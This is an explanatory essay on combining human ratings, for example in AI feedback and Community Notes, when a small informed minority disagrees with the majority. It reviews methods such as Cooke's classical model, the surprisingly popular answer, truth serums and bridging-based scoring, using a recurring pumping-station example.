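Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a method, often called the classical model, that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. Scientists used it during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Each expert gives a range for an unknown quantity, usually a low value that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that the true value has a 5% chance of exceeding. The experts do this both for the questions that matter and for the test questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know.

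The method scores each expert in two ways. Statistical accuracy measures how plausible the expert's results on the test questions would be if the expert's stated probabilities were right. An expert whose 90% ranges miss seven or more of ten true values gets a very low score, because this would happen to a well-calibrated expert only about nine times in a million. Informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are, so that nobody can do well just by giving very wide ones. The analyst multiplies the two scores, excludes experts whose statistical accuracy is below a chosen threshold, and averages the remaining experts' probability distributions, weighted by their multiplied scores.

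In a common version of the method, an expert's weight also varies from question to question. An operator who gives narrow ranges for her own station and wide ranges for others gets more weight on questions about her station, without having to declare herself an expert.

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) set the weights using 80% of the test questions in each of 33 studies, then checked the results on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 studies on a score that combines accuracy and informativeness. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and Cooke's weights scored higher in 42. The benefit came from narrower ranges. Average statistical accuracy was slightly lower with Cooke's weights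 (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54), where a perfectly calibrated assessor would average 0.5.

Cooke co-wrote both evaluations. Earlier tests of his method by other researchers gave mixed results. Colson and Cooke recount that one found an advantage in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Another pair of researchers found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Both tests removed one question at a time, a procedure Cooke argues is biased against his method.

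One of the newer results is encouraging for lone dissenters. In studies where the method gave all the weight to one expert, its combined score was on average twice that of equal weighting, compared with 1.4 times in the other studies. Giving one person the whole decision can therefore work if the test questions have identified the right person. Titles alone would not have identified that person, since Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate.

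The method assumes that people who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real ones. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how easily the two sets of questions can differ. Test questions about salmonella cases in particular Dutch provinces suit a study of future cases in those provinces, but for a study of national cases they cover only a neighbouring subject. Hanea and Nane say researchers don't yet know how well experts can extrapolate between neighbouring subjects, and they see no reason to expect skill on one type of task to carry over to another.

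For the pumping station, a well-read engineer would probably get the most weight if the test questions were about pumps in general. Questions about the station's history would favour the crew, but they might simply remember the answers. It would be better to ask about something not yet measured, such as what a second instrument will read next Tuesday at several points in the station. But if one of those points is next to the faulty gauge, the reading there will expose the fault directly, and the developer will no longer need to weight anyone's opinion.

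### The surprisingly popular answer

A single question can also be enough to identify an informed minority, without test questions or past records. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect others to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect many others to say yes, because they can see why the mistake is tempting. So "no" gets more votes than the group as a whole predicted, and the method selects it.

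The mathematical argument assumes that people interpret evidence rationally and share the same background beliefs, including beliefs about how the votes would divide if each answer were true. Suppose that a share s of people would vote for Plan B if it were the better plan, and a smaller share t would vote for it if it were not. Someone who gives Plan B a probability q of being better will predict that its share of the vote will be

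qs + (1 − q)t.

This is below s unless the person is certain of Plan B. If Plan B is better, its actual share will be about s, which is higher than the average prediction. The same applies to Plan A if it is better.

The method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than confidence-weighted voting in tests that included state capitals, general knowledge, diagnoses of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It also suits tacit knowledge, because nobody has to give a reason. The operator only has to choose a plan and recognise that others will probably choose differently.

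Suppose that 60 of the 200 raters have used this model of gauge elsewhere and know that it often reads high. They vote for Plan B and predict that 30% of the pool will do the same. The other 140 vote for Plan A and predict that only 10% will choose Plan B. The average prediction for Plan B is

0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 10% = 16%.

Plan B actually gets 30%, so the method chooses it, although it lost the vote by 140 to 60.

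In the original case, only the two operators know about the gauge. They vote for Plan B and correctly predict that it will get 1% of the vote. The other 198 have no reason to prefer Plan B, but they know that some raters are careless or have unusual tastes, so they predict 5%. The average prediction is 4.96%. Plan B gets 1%, less than predicted, so the method chooses Plan A.

The two operators cannot change this result by predicting differently, because the average would be 4.95% even if they predicted zero. If they predict correctly, Plan B can win only if the other raters expect it to get less than 1% of the vote. That is unlikely in practice. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and if every comparison had split them in the same proportion, about 16% would have been in the minority each time.

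The failure comes from the assumption about shared beliefs. Raters who knew exactly how many votes Plan B would get in each situation could notice that two votes were more than usual, but real raters can't predict that precisely. Votes also vary randomly. If 5% of raters choose the worse plan by mistake, the number of mistaken votes in a pool of 200 will typically vary by about three from one plan to the next, so two extra votes would be hard to distinguish from chance.

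A smaller and better-chosen pool could restore the method's advantage. Suppose the developer asks a crew of ten, and only the two who know about the gauge vote for Plan B, giving it 20% of the vote. If those two predict 20% and the other eight predict 5%, Plan B wins because its share is higher than the average prediction of 8%.

### Weighting by confidence

Asking raters how sure they are seems simpler. If a rater's stated confidence is accurate, the log-odds rule can use it in place of a track record. The operator could then have a large influence on plans for her own station and very little on plans for other stations.

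*Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists as an open question whether weighting training signals by raters' confidence would improve alignment. It suggests giving less weight either to a rater's less confident choices or to raters whose confidence is poorly calibrated. Weighting individual choices suits situated experts better because their knowledge covers only some items, but it relies on raters recognizing which items those are. Weighting raters by calibration requires items with known answers, and the judgment of an operator who is overconfident about most plans would count for less even on the one plan where she is right.

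The participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment judged their own knowledge poorly, and a healthy gauge reading and a tidy plan could make the 198 raters quite confident. Even if each rater reported only 55% confidence, their combined weight would be about 40, compared with 9.2 for two operators who were each 99% confident. Confidence weights should therefore also account for shared errors.

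An AI judge's confidence may be an estimate of how many people prefer an answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained AI judges to predict what share of a population would prefer each of two answers, using an AI model to simulate the raters. Such a judge could report that 1% of people prefer Plan B, a minority that a simple verdict would leave out. But that 1% would describe how people vote, not the probability that Plan B is better.

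### False claims of expertise

Any rule that gives confident people or self-declared experts more influence encourages raters to exaggerate. Because false claims can easily outnumber true ones, extra weight for claimed expertise could make the verdict worse. If ten of the other raters falsely said that they knew the station, giving all twelve claimants extra weight would add five times as much weight to Plan A as to Plan B.

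When the right answer eventually becomes known, payment can discourage exaggeration. Li and colleagues trained some of their AI judges with the Brier reward,

1 − (p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The same rule works for people. A rater who is really 60% sure can expect a reward of 0.76 for saying so, but only 0.64 for claiming to be 95% sure. This makes honesty the best policy for raters who care only about the payment. It would not deter someone who stands to gain more from the verdict itself, such as a contractor who wants the overhaul.

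If nobody will ever learn the right answer, a developer could try the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). People again give an answer and predict how others will answer. They receive one score for accurate predictions and another for giving an answer that is more common than predicted, equal to

ln(actual share / average predicted share),

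where the average is a geometric mean. In a large group that meets assumptions like those of the surprisingly popular method, honesty is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest.

At the pumping station, this scheme would penalise the experts. If the average prediction is that Plan B will get about 5% of the vote and it gets 1%, each operator's vote for it scores ln(1/5), or about −1.6. A vote for Plan A would have scored slightly above zero. After a few rounds, the operators might learn to keep quiet about the gauge.

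A developer can reduce the reward for false claims more simply by letting a dissenter trigger a check but not decide the verdict. Shapley and Grofman note that when one option is more desirable in advance, the other should need more than an ordinary weighted majority. The time at stake matters in a similar way. If checking the gauge takes one day and would prevent a breakdown that would delay work by 40 days, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance of that breakdown is above 2.5%.

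A dissenter can raise the probability that far without being an outstanding judge. If she is right only 60% of the time, and the 198 raters again count as one bloc that is right 90% of the time, the difference in weight is 0.41 − 2.2, or about −1.8. Plan B then still has a 14% chance of being the better plan. If that is also roughly the chance that the pump will break under Plan A, the developer should check the gauge even though Plan A is more likely to be better. Someone who lies about knowing the station gets a one-day inspection, and the result goes on their record. Someone other than the person who raised the alarm should do the inspection, particularly if it pays overtime.

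## What disagreement among raters can mean

Checking the gauge takes only a day, but a developer cannot send someone to the station after every objection. If 5% of the 198 raters who know nothing about the gauge choose Plan B by mistake, that adds about ten votes to the two from the operators. These roughly twelve dissenting votes look identical in the data, but the right response to each one depends on why the rater disagreed.

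### Five sources of disagreement

Raters sometimes disagree because some of them are careless. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people to judge the safety of chatbot conversations and later removed 19 for poor work. Some of the 19 had finished suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. An aggregation rule should discard careless ratings or give them little weight. Speed is an imperfect sign of carelessness, though, because an operator who recognises a fault at a glance is also fast.

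An ambiguous question can divide people who know the same facts. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. The developer should rewrite the question or accept both years, since a majority vote would only show which reading is more common.

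Raters may also disagree because they have different values. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 49% of young Malaysians supported special privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups), while 48% preferred equal treatment regardless of race and religion. If raters split this way over an AI's answer, there may be no better-informed side. The rule should preserve the split, or someone accountable should openly choose which view the AI will follow.

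Raters can also disagree because their experiences differ. Aroyo and colleagues mention earlier research in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged the toxicity of comments differently from raters who belonged to neither group. People often targeted by an insult may recognise it in a remark that others find harmless. A rule should require reporting these groups' ratings separately and giving more weight to the people the remark would affect.

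Finally, one rater may know something that the others don't. Unlike the effect of a remark, which can differ from person to person, the pressure in a pump has only one true value, so a compromise between the operators and the other 198 raters would make no sense. Someone should check the operators' objection and, if it is confirmed, let it decide the verdict.

### From noise to information

Developers of machine-learning datasets traditionally asked several people to label each item and kept only the majority's answer, treating most disagreement as noise. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) objected that interpretation is subjective and that the spread of answers shows the range of reasonable interpretations.

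*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) describes CrowdTruth, a method that preserves disagreement among raters. In one example, ten people describe a sound with keywords. Five write "animal", three "dog barking" and two "walking". A majority vote keeps only "animal", while CrowdTruth scores the three descriptions at 0.79, 0.47 and 0.31. A model that learns from these scores therefore also receives the more specific description, "dog barking".

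CrowdTruth traces disagreement to the worker, the item or the label, so that an unclear sentence doesn't count too heavily against the people who read it. But it still measures a worker's quality by agreement with other workers, so, like Dawid and Skene's method, it penalises an operator who judges ten plans correctly while four generalists all make the same four mistakes. Under the formulas in *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018), she scores 0.36 in the first round and each generalist scores 0.88. Aroyo and Welty claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", which fits the description of a sound better than it fits the pressure in a pump.

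*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) brings together research from several fields and divides it into work that tries to resolve variation and work that embraces it. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. She treats slips of attention as errors, and says that researchers have largely overlooked how to tell errors from useful signal. A case where two raters are right and everyone else is wrong does not quite fit either category.

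The DICES dataset made disagreement easier to study. After removing careless raters, Aroyo and colleagues had ratings from 104 people for each of 350 conversations, whereas most projects use three to five ratings per conversation. In-house safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. On 30% of all 350, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe".

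The experts may have flagged more dangers than the crowd because the crowd often misses dangers that experts recognise. But these experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they may just have applied a stricter standard. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from error and poor task design.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer choose whose judgement counts. Their data contained 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity, with five ratings per comment. The method has four steps:

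1. A model learns to predict how each person would rate a new comment, using the text, the person's past ratings and recorded traits such as gender, age and politics.
2. The developer fills the seats of a jury, for example by giving six of twelve seats to women or by choosing particular people.
3. For each new comment, the program draws many juries that fit this description, predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury.
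4. The program returns the median jury's verdict and shows how many juries would have decided differently.

When eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries this way, 14% of the classifications changed. The program can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict, so a developer can see whose absence from the jury affects the result.

At the pumping station, a developer using jury learning could reserve jury seats for people who have worked there, if the dataset records who has. Two operators on a jury of twelve would still be outvoted. More seriously, a model predicts how each juror would vote. If the operators have never rated a plan that relies on this gauge, the model has no basis for predicting that they would reject one. Jury learning can give more weight to views that people have already expressed, but only the operators can supply the new fact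 about the gauge.

Researchers still commonly treat disagreement among raters as technical noise. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) describe this as a "consensus trap" in their review of annotation research published at seven leading venues between 2020 and 2025, which narrowed 30,897 records to 3,042. Other work from 2026 offers competing explanations of what the disagreement consists of.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

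In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) attribute disagreement among raters to differences in professional philosophy. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, on problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and collected answers to each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising together. Each then rated all 360 answers alone, from 1 to 5, on eight qualities such as correctness, empathy and clarity about the AI's limits.

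The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers. Values below 0.40 count as poor, and the results ranged from 0.087 for clarity about limits to 0.295 for active listening. The overall figure was 0.269, so about 73% of the variation came from differences between the raters and from measurement error. Raters disagreed more about answers that might support suicidal thoughts than about answers on ADHD.

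In interviews afterwards, one psychiatrist (A) put avoiding harm first, another (B) cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third (C) emphasised cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the differences follow from coherent clinical philosophies, and that an average of the three psychiatrists' ratings reflects none of their judgements.

The disagreement was not random. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for clarity about limits, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. A filter that looks for uniform ratings, like the one for DICES, might have flagged C as careless. But the interview showed that C's rule was to give a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

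The psychiatrists seem partly to have read the same question in two ways. A developer could ask separately whether the AI identifies itself as an AI in its answer and whether it refers the user to a professional. The psychiatrists would presumably agree on both. They might still disagree about whether an AI must always identify itself, but that dispute over values is much narrower than the agreement figures suggest. If each psychiatrist compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them, as in RLHF, it would also no longer matter that some are consistently stricter than others.

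The study has only one psychiatrist for each philosophy, so it cannot separate the effect of philosophy from that of personal habit. Its account of C's outlook is also unclear. Jafari and colleagues infer that C saw the most potential harm because C gave the highest scores on the harm scales, but they also define 5 as the best score on every scale, which would mean that C saw the least. And because each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, nobody knows how often they would have scored the same answer differently a second time.

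### Several acceptable answers, or no opinion at all

Chua and colleagues suspect that many questions have more than one good answer, and that forcing raters to choose one creates a winner even when others are just as acceptable. They asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three AI answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging the answers to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more judges, so a system that keeps only one winner would discard other answers that most judges accepted.

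That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted each answer independently at random at that rate, at least two answers would still have passed on about 80% of the prompts. The reasons that participants wrote are better evidence. On a question about a village proverb, for example, all three judges accepted some practical advice, and two also accepted an explanation that the proverb was a gentle invitation, not an insult.

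Asking raters to approve or reject each plan separately could help the pump operators. If the other 198 raters find Plan B fussy but acceptable, and only the operators reject Plan A, then Plan B wins by 200 approvals to 198. Three careless rejections of Plan B would reverse this result. Even then, the operators' votes would appear as warnings about Plan A that a developer could investigate, rather than as an unusual preference for Plan B.

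Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings express no real opinion. In their account, a rater may have a genuine preference, have no view, form one on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment, or misunderstand the task. Among people who had rated the same chatbot reply more than once, they found one who had given a routine greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

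The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to the person having no real opinion, 14 to opinions constructed on the spot, four to problems with the task and one to a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings. In a wider set of near-identical pairs from the same dataset, scores differed by 15 points or more in about 20% of pairs.

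Wording also affected the ratings. In a second dataset, one person gave harmfulness ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, although the requests meant much the same thing. Inconsistent raters also tended to see less harm, so their errors did not cancel out. Removing these raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better reward model. They also note that consistency checks cannot detect someone who interprets the criteria differently but always in the same way, as psychiatrist C seems to have done.

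### Tests that can separate the sources

A developer can ask the rater again, ask for reasons, let the raters discuss the case or wait for the outcome. Each source of disagreement should produce a different pattern of results:

| Source | Asking again | Reason given | After discussion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Objection usually disappears | None, or one that doesn't fit | Rater withdraws it | Rarely supports the rater |
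| Ambiguous question | May change with the wording | Reveals another reading | Ends when the question is clear | Depends on the reading |
| Different values | Objection persists | Appeals to a goal or principle | Disagreement persists | Does not settle it |
| Different experience | Objection persists | Describes what the rater has lived through | May narrow | May differ between groups |
| Knowledge | Persists until the facts change | States a fact others can check | Others change their minds | Supports the rater |

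Asking dissenters again takes little effort and removes most careless objections. Suppose the developer rewords the two plans and shows them to the twelve dissenters a week later. If the ten careless raters again make mistakes 5% of the time, on average only 0.5 of them will object again, while both operators will. This raises the operators' share of the objectors from 17% to about 80%.

This calculation assumes that the ten made random mistakes, but someone who simply likes thorough plans will choose Plan B every time. An operator may also change her answer for a good reason. If the crew replaced the gauge during the week, she should switch to Plan A, and a filter for consistency would wrongly count the switch against her.

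Raters' reasons help separate persistent objections that reflect taste, such as a preference for thorough plans, from those that someone can check, such as a claim that a gauge has read high since a repair. But people's explanations may be neater than the thinking that led to their ratings. This may be true of the interviews by Jafari and colleagues, which took place after the psychiatrists had finished rating.

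### Eye scans and the limits of a majority vote

An older medical study, *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), shows what discussion can add to a vote. Three retina specialists independently graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale. They then adjudicated their disagreements by reviewing each disputed image until they reached a consensus.

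The consensus identified 210 cases of moderate or worse disease among 1,813 usable images. Individual specialists had found 74% to 82% of these cases, and their majority vote had found 88.1%. The vote had missed the other 25 and graded 22 of them as showing no disease at all.

The discussions revealed several sources of disagreement. Dust on a lens could look like a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. The written definitions did not clearly separate some grades, and the specialists resolved many disputes by agreeing on more precise definitions. For a related condition, diabetic macular edema, some specialists had counted fatty deposits across a wider area than the protocol specified.

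The researchers also compared the consensus with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists. A retina specialist reviewed the 193 differences and attributed 36% to microaneurysms the ophthalmologists had missed and 20% to confusion over image artefacts such as dust. A vote would treat all these differences alike, although some require a second look at the photograph and others require a better definition.

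Krause and colleagues used the consensus as the correct answer, so their figures cannot show how often the consensus was wrong. Adjudication changed 113 of the majority's grades, 97 of them towards more severe disease, and a persuasive specialist could have caused some of these changes. Specialists can point to a spot in the photograph for the others to examine, which helps guard against this. A different kind of scan, or the patient's later health, would be a more independent check.

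Adjudication takes a lot of time, but developers may not need to do much of it. Krause and colleagues adjudicated a set of images only 0.22% the size of their training set and used it to tune their model, which then performed about as well as individual specialists.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped their three psychiatrists, who had already discussed the scales and had different philosophies. One of them remarked that there is "no blood test for a good response". Pressure to agree could also hide legitimate differences. These are good reasons not to force a consensus, but the researchers did not try adjudication on the 360 answers. The eye specialists had also begun with shared written definitions, which they found too vague. Even if the psychiatrists had still disagreed, discussion could have shown which differences remained once they all understood the question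 the same way.

### When the rater cannot explain

Tacit knowledge weakens most of these tests. Suppose the operator can say only that Plan A feels wrong. She will repeat her objection in a second rating, but she would also do so if it were only a matter of taste. If the developer asks for a reason, she may have none, which looks like carelessness, or she may give a plausible but false one, such as the pump's age. If an engineer then shows that the pump is fairly new, the developer might dismiss a sound judgement because the explanation was wrong.

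Discussion also lacks the advantage it had with the eye scans, because the operator has nothing to point to. If she gives in, the record will show a consensus.

Checking outcomes doesn't require her to explain anything, but they may come only once a year, and acting on her objection can destroy the evidence. If the crew overhauls the pump early, nobody will see whether it would have broken, so the crew would have to inspect the old parts for wear and report the result to the developer.

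A developer can still learn something by changing the plan instead of questioning the operator. One version might use different wording, another might move the overhaul date, and a third might rely on a second pressure gauge. If the operator rejects every version that relies on the original gauge and accepts every version that doesn't, her judgement probably depends on that gauge, even if she never mentions it. A rater who merely dislikes delay would respond to changes in the overhaul date. The method requires someone to think of varying the gauge.

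## What Community Notes shows about requiring agreement across divides

When raters disagree because their values differ, a majority vote only shows which camp is larger. Bridging is a rule for combining ratings that tries to correct for this by rewarding content that gets good ratings from people who usually disagree. The best-documented example is Community Notes, in which users of X (formerly Twitter) add corrections to misleading posts. X publishes the ratings and scoring code, so researchers can study how the rule scores a correct note that few raters can assess.

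### From a draft to a public note

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026) lists the conditions for joining: six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record. New contributors can only rate other people's notes. They can write their own after their ratings have helped five notes reach a verdict (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, *Community Notes*, 2025).

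A note is a short text about a post, with a link to a source. Other contributors rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows the note to everyone if enough contributors "from different points of view" find it helpful. X first waits at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings, and can extend the wait to three hours if a statistical model predicts that the note will soon lose its helpful status. Notes without enough agreement either way keep the label "needs more ratings", and most of them never lose it.

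*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that X displayed 8.3% of the notes people submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. The share has not changed much since. Figures in *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) imply that X displayed about 9.6% of 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026.

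### How the scoring works

Until the end of February 2022, a note needed a large majority. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, put the threshold at 84% of raters. X then switched to a model that predicts each rating as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

A helpful rating counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The terms are:

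- μ, the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful
- i_u, the leniency of rater u
- i_n, the helpfulness of note n once the other terms have explained what they can
- f_u and f_n, the positions of the rater and the note on a single line with zero in the middle

The product f_u × f_n raises the predicted rating when the rater's and note's factors have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

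The program adjusts all these numbers until its predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. It has no data on anyone's politics, but people who rate notes alike end up with similar positions. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) uses the same penalties as X, which are five times higher for leniency and helpfulness than for positions. So if the positions can explain why people liked a note, the note gets a low helpfulness value.

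Truong and colleagues take the basic display rule from X's published code and its release notes. A note appears if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n lies between −0.5 and 0.5. X also uses separate models for some topics and groups of users, and several other filters.

Suppose that μ is 0.3, that all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and that they belong to two camps at +1 and −1. Twenty people rate each of two notes. Ignoring the penalties, the model gives these results:

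| | One-sided note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Camp at +1 | 18 helpful | 9 helpful, 1 not |
| Camp at −1 | 2 not helpful | 9 helpful, 1 not |
| Average rating | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Note position f_n | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note helpfulness i_n | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Displayed | No | Yes |

Both notes would have passed the old majority rule. The one-sided note got its high average because 18 of its 20 raters came from the camp that liked it. If ten people from each camp had rated it and voted as their camps did, its average would have been 0.5, and subtracting the overall mean of 0.3 gives a helpfulness of 0.2. In this example, the helpfulness term estimates how a politically balanced panel would have rated the note.

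### A correct note that few people can assess

A politically balanced panel can still lack the knowledge to judge a note. Suppose the water company posts on X that its pump is in good condition and the overhaul can wait, and one of the two operators writes a note saying that the gauge has read high since a repair. A hundred people from each camp rate the note. The two operators mark it helpful, and the other 198 mark it not helpful because they find it implausible. The average is 0.01, so the note's helpfulness is 0.01 − 0.3 = −0.29. The result is the same whether or not the operators belong to the same camp.

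This is because the model works out positions from ratings alone and has no information about where anyone works. A disagreement can noticeably affect those positions only if it recurs over many notes, as political disagreements do. The operators disagree with everyone else about one gauge but presumably rate most other notes like the rest of their political camps, so the model places them in those camps. The helpfulness term then measures approval that the two camps share. If both camps lack the same fact, they make the same mistake, and correcting for politics doesn't remove it.

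Contributors may also skip a note they can't judge. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) say in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note effectively needs ten ratings before X will display it, and that 54% of undecided notes have fewer. If only the two people who know the station rate the operator's note, it will stay undecided.

The rules for contributors put someone with a single important fact at a disadvantage. According to Bertani and colleagues, people must submit at least ten ratings before any of them count towards a note's score, so an operator who joined just to support her colleague's note would have no effect at first. Community Notes also gives more weight to contributors who are good at predicting what people with different views will find helpful, which a person can do without knowing anything about pumps. Like screening raters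 by their agreement with the majority, this weighting could count against an operator who mostly rates notes about her own station.

X gives some unexpected objections extra weight. If many more raters mark a note as incorrect than the model predicts, the note needs a higher score to appear, and X may block it entirely. Specialists could therefore stop a false note if enough of them objected, but this rule cannot help a note appear.

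The operator's best chance is to provide evidence that raters can check without knowing anything about the station, such as a link to the repair log or a photograph of a second gauge showing the true pressure. If this persuades 90% of each camp, the note's helpfulness rises to 0.6 and X displays it.

### Links, fact-checkers and unwritten knowledge

If this account is right, notes with good sources should do better than notes without them. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2025 study by Solovev and Pröllochs in which the odds of a note being judged helpful were 2.33 times as high if it had an external link. If half of the judgements of notes without a link were favourable, 70% would be favourable for notes with one. Notes that linked to highly biased sources did worse, whichever side the source favoured. Part of the difference may be because people who add links also write better notes, or write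 about claims that are easier to settle.

Stewart and colleagues searched 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025 for links to 185 professional fact-checking organisations, all members of the International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies fact-checkers. Only 3.2% of the notes contained such a link. X displayed 12.7% of those notes and 8.1% of the rest. The pattern varied by language. In Japanese, X displayed 25.2% of the notes that cited a fact-checker, compared with 11.6% of all notes. In Italian, it displayed 6.9% of the notes that cited a fact-checker, compared with 8.0% of all notes.

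These figures also imply that about 95% of displayed notes cited no professional fact-checker. Contributors evidently find other evidence that persuades both sides, and the study does not suggest that a note needs an official expert's support. Stewart and colleagues could not see the posts that the notes were about, so they could not check whether fact-checkers tend to cover claims that people agree on more easily.

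Requiring a link excludes some knowledge. Stewart and colleagues compare Community Notes with Wikipedia, which requires published sources and so can't directly include first-hand experience or oral testimony. They expect similar gaps in Community Notes. If the Cumbrian farmers had written a note in 1986 warning about fencing in hill sheep, they might have had nothing to link to.

Even published local facts can be hard for an AI to use. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes building an AI program that drafts notes about American elections. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors. An election official might use Facebook to explain a suspicious-looking video, but the program often can't read the post. It then has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the information elsewhere.

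Good evidence is sometimes not enough to get a note through the rating process. DiResta recounts a rumour that officials had rigged the vote count in a Los Angeles mayoral election, based on a screenshot of a news agency's website taken while the agency was updating the results. The news agency, the state's governor and law enforcement officials all disputed the rumour, and both people and AI programs submitted notes, but none passed. The facts were public, so the obstacle was political disagreement rather than a need for knowledge that only a few people held.

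### Trust in institutions

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether a single line can represent the disagreements between raters. They refitted the basic model, giving each person and note a position on two lines instead of one. They used 212.9 million ratings that 1.07 million people had given to 2.33 million notes by mid-June 2026.

To test whether the extra line was real, they hid 2% of the ratings in a smaller set from July and predicted them. The typical error was 0.377 with no positions, 0.309 with one line, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. Two lines therefore capture nearly all the disagreement that this kind of model can find.

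Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the main line as left against right, and the other as trust in institutions such as health agencies and established news outlets. Notes about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine lie furthest out on the trust line. When the researchers learned raters' positions only from other topics, using two lines instead of one reduced the error on COVID-19 notes from 0.335 to 0.271. This shows that people have some stable viewpoint besides politics that applies across topics, though it doesn't prove that the viewpoint is trust. The researchers acknowledge that differences in leniency or region might explain part of it.

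How much a note divides people along the trust line is strongly related to whether X displays it. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically, X displayed 71.5% of those that divided people least over trust and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding the trust line to the model would not be enough to publish the notes that divided people most over trust. Their helpfulness scores are low whether the model uses one line or two, so they would still fail X's current rule, and some may just be worse notes.

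The ratings in these cases can't show whether the people who trust institutions are an informed minority or are too ready to accept official mistakes. On a question about vaccines, they may well be better informed. X could require agreement across both the political divide and the divide over trust in institutions, or it could accept agreement across either one, but neither rule would measure who knows the subject. Under the first, a vaccine researcher's note would have to persuade people who distrust vaccine researchers as well as people from both political camps. Under the second, more notes would appear, including some that one political camp rejects.

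### Languages with few raters

Notes in a small language also have few people who can assess them. Andreou and Sirivianos found only 1,921 notes in Greek script, 0.08% of the total. X displayed 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% of all notes in the dataset. The dataset left out notes with fewer than five ratings.

The main cause was a shortage of ratings. Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. When the researchers adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%, slightly above the overall rate, and the Korean rate rose from 14.2% to 22.8%. Of the ten language communities, only Hindi remained below the overall rate after the adjustment, at 9.3%. The counts are approximate because the program identified languages by their scripts and accents.

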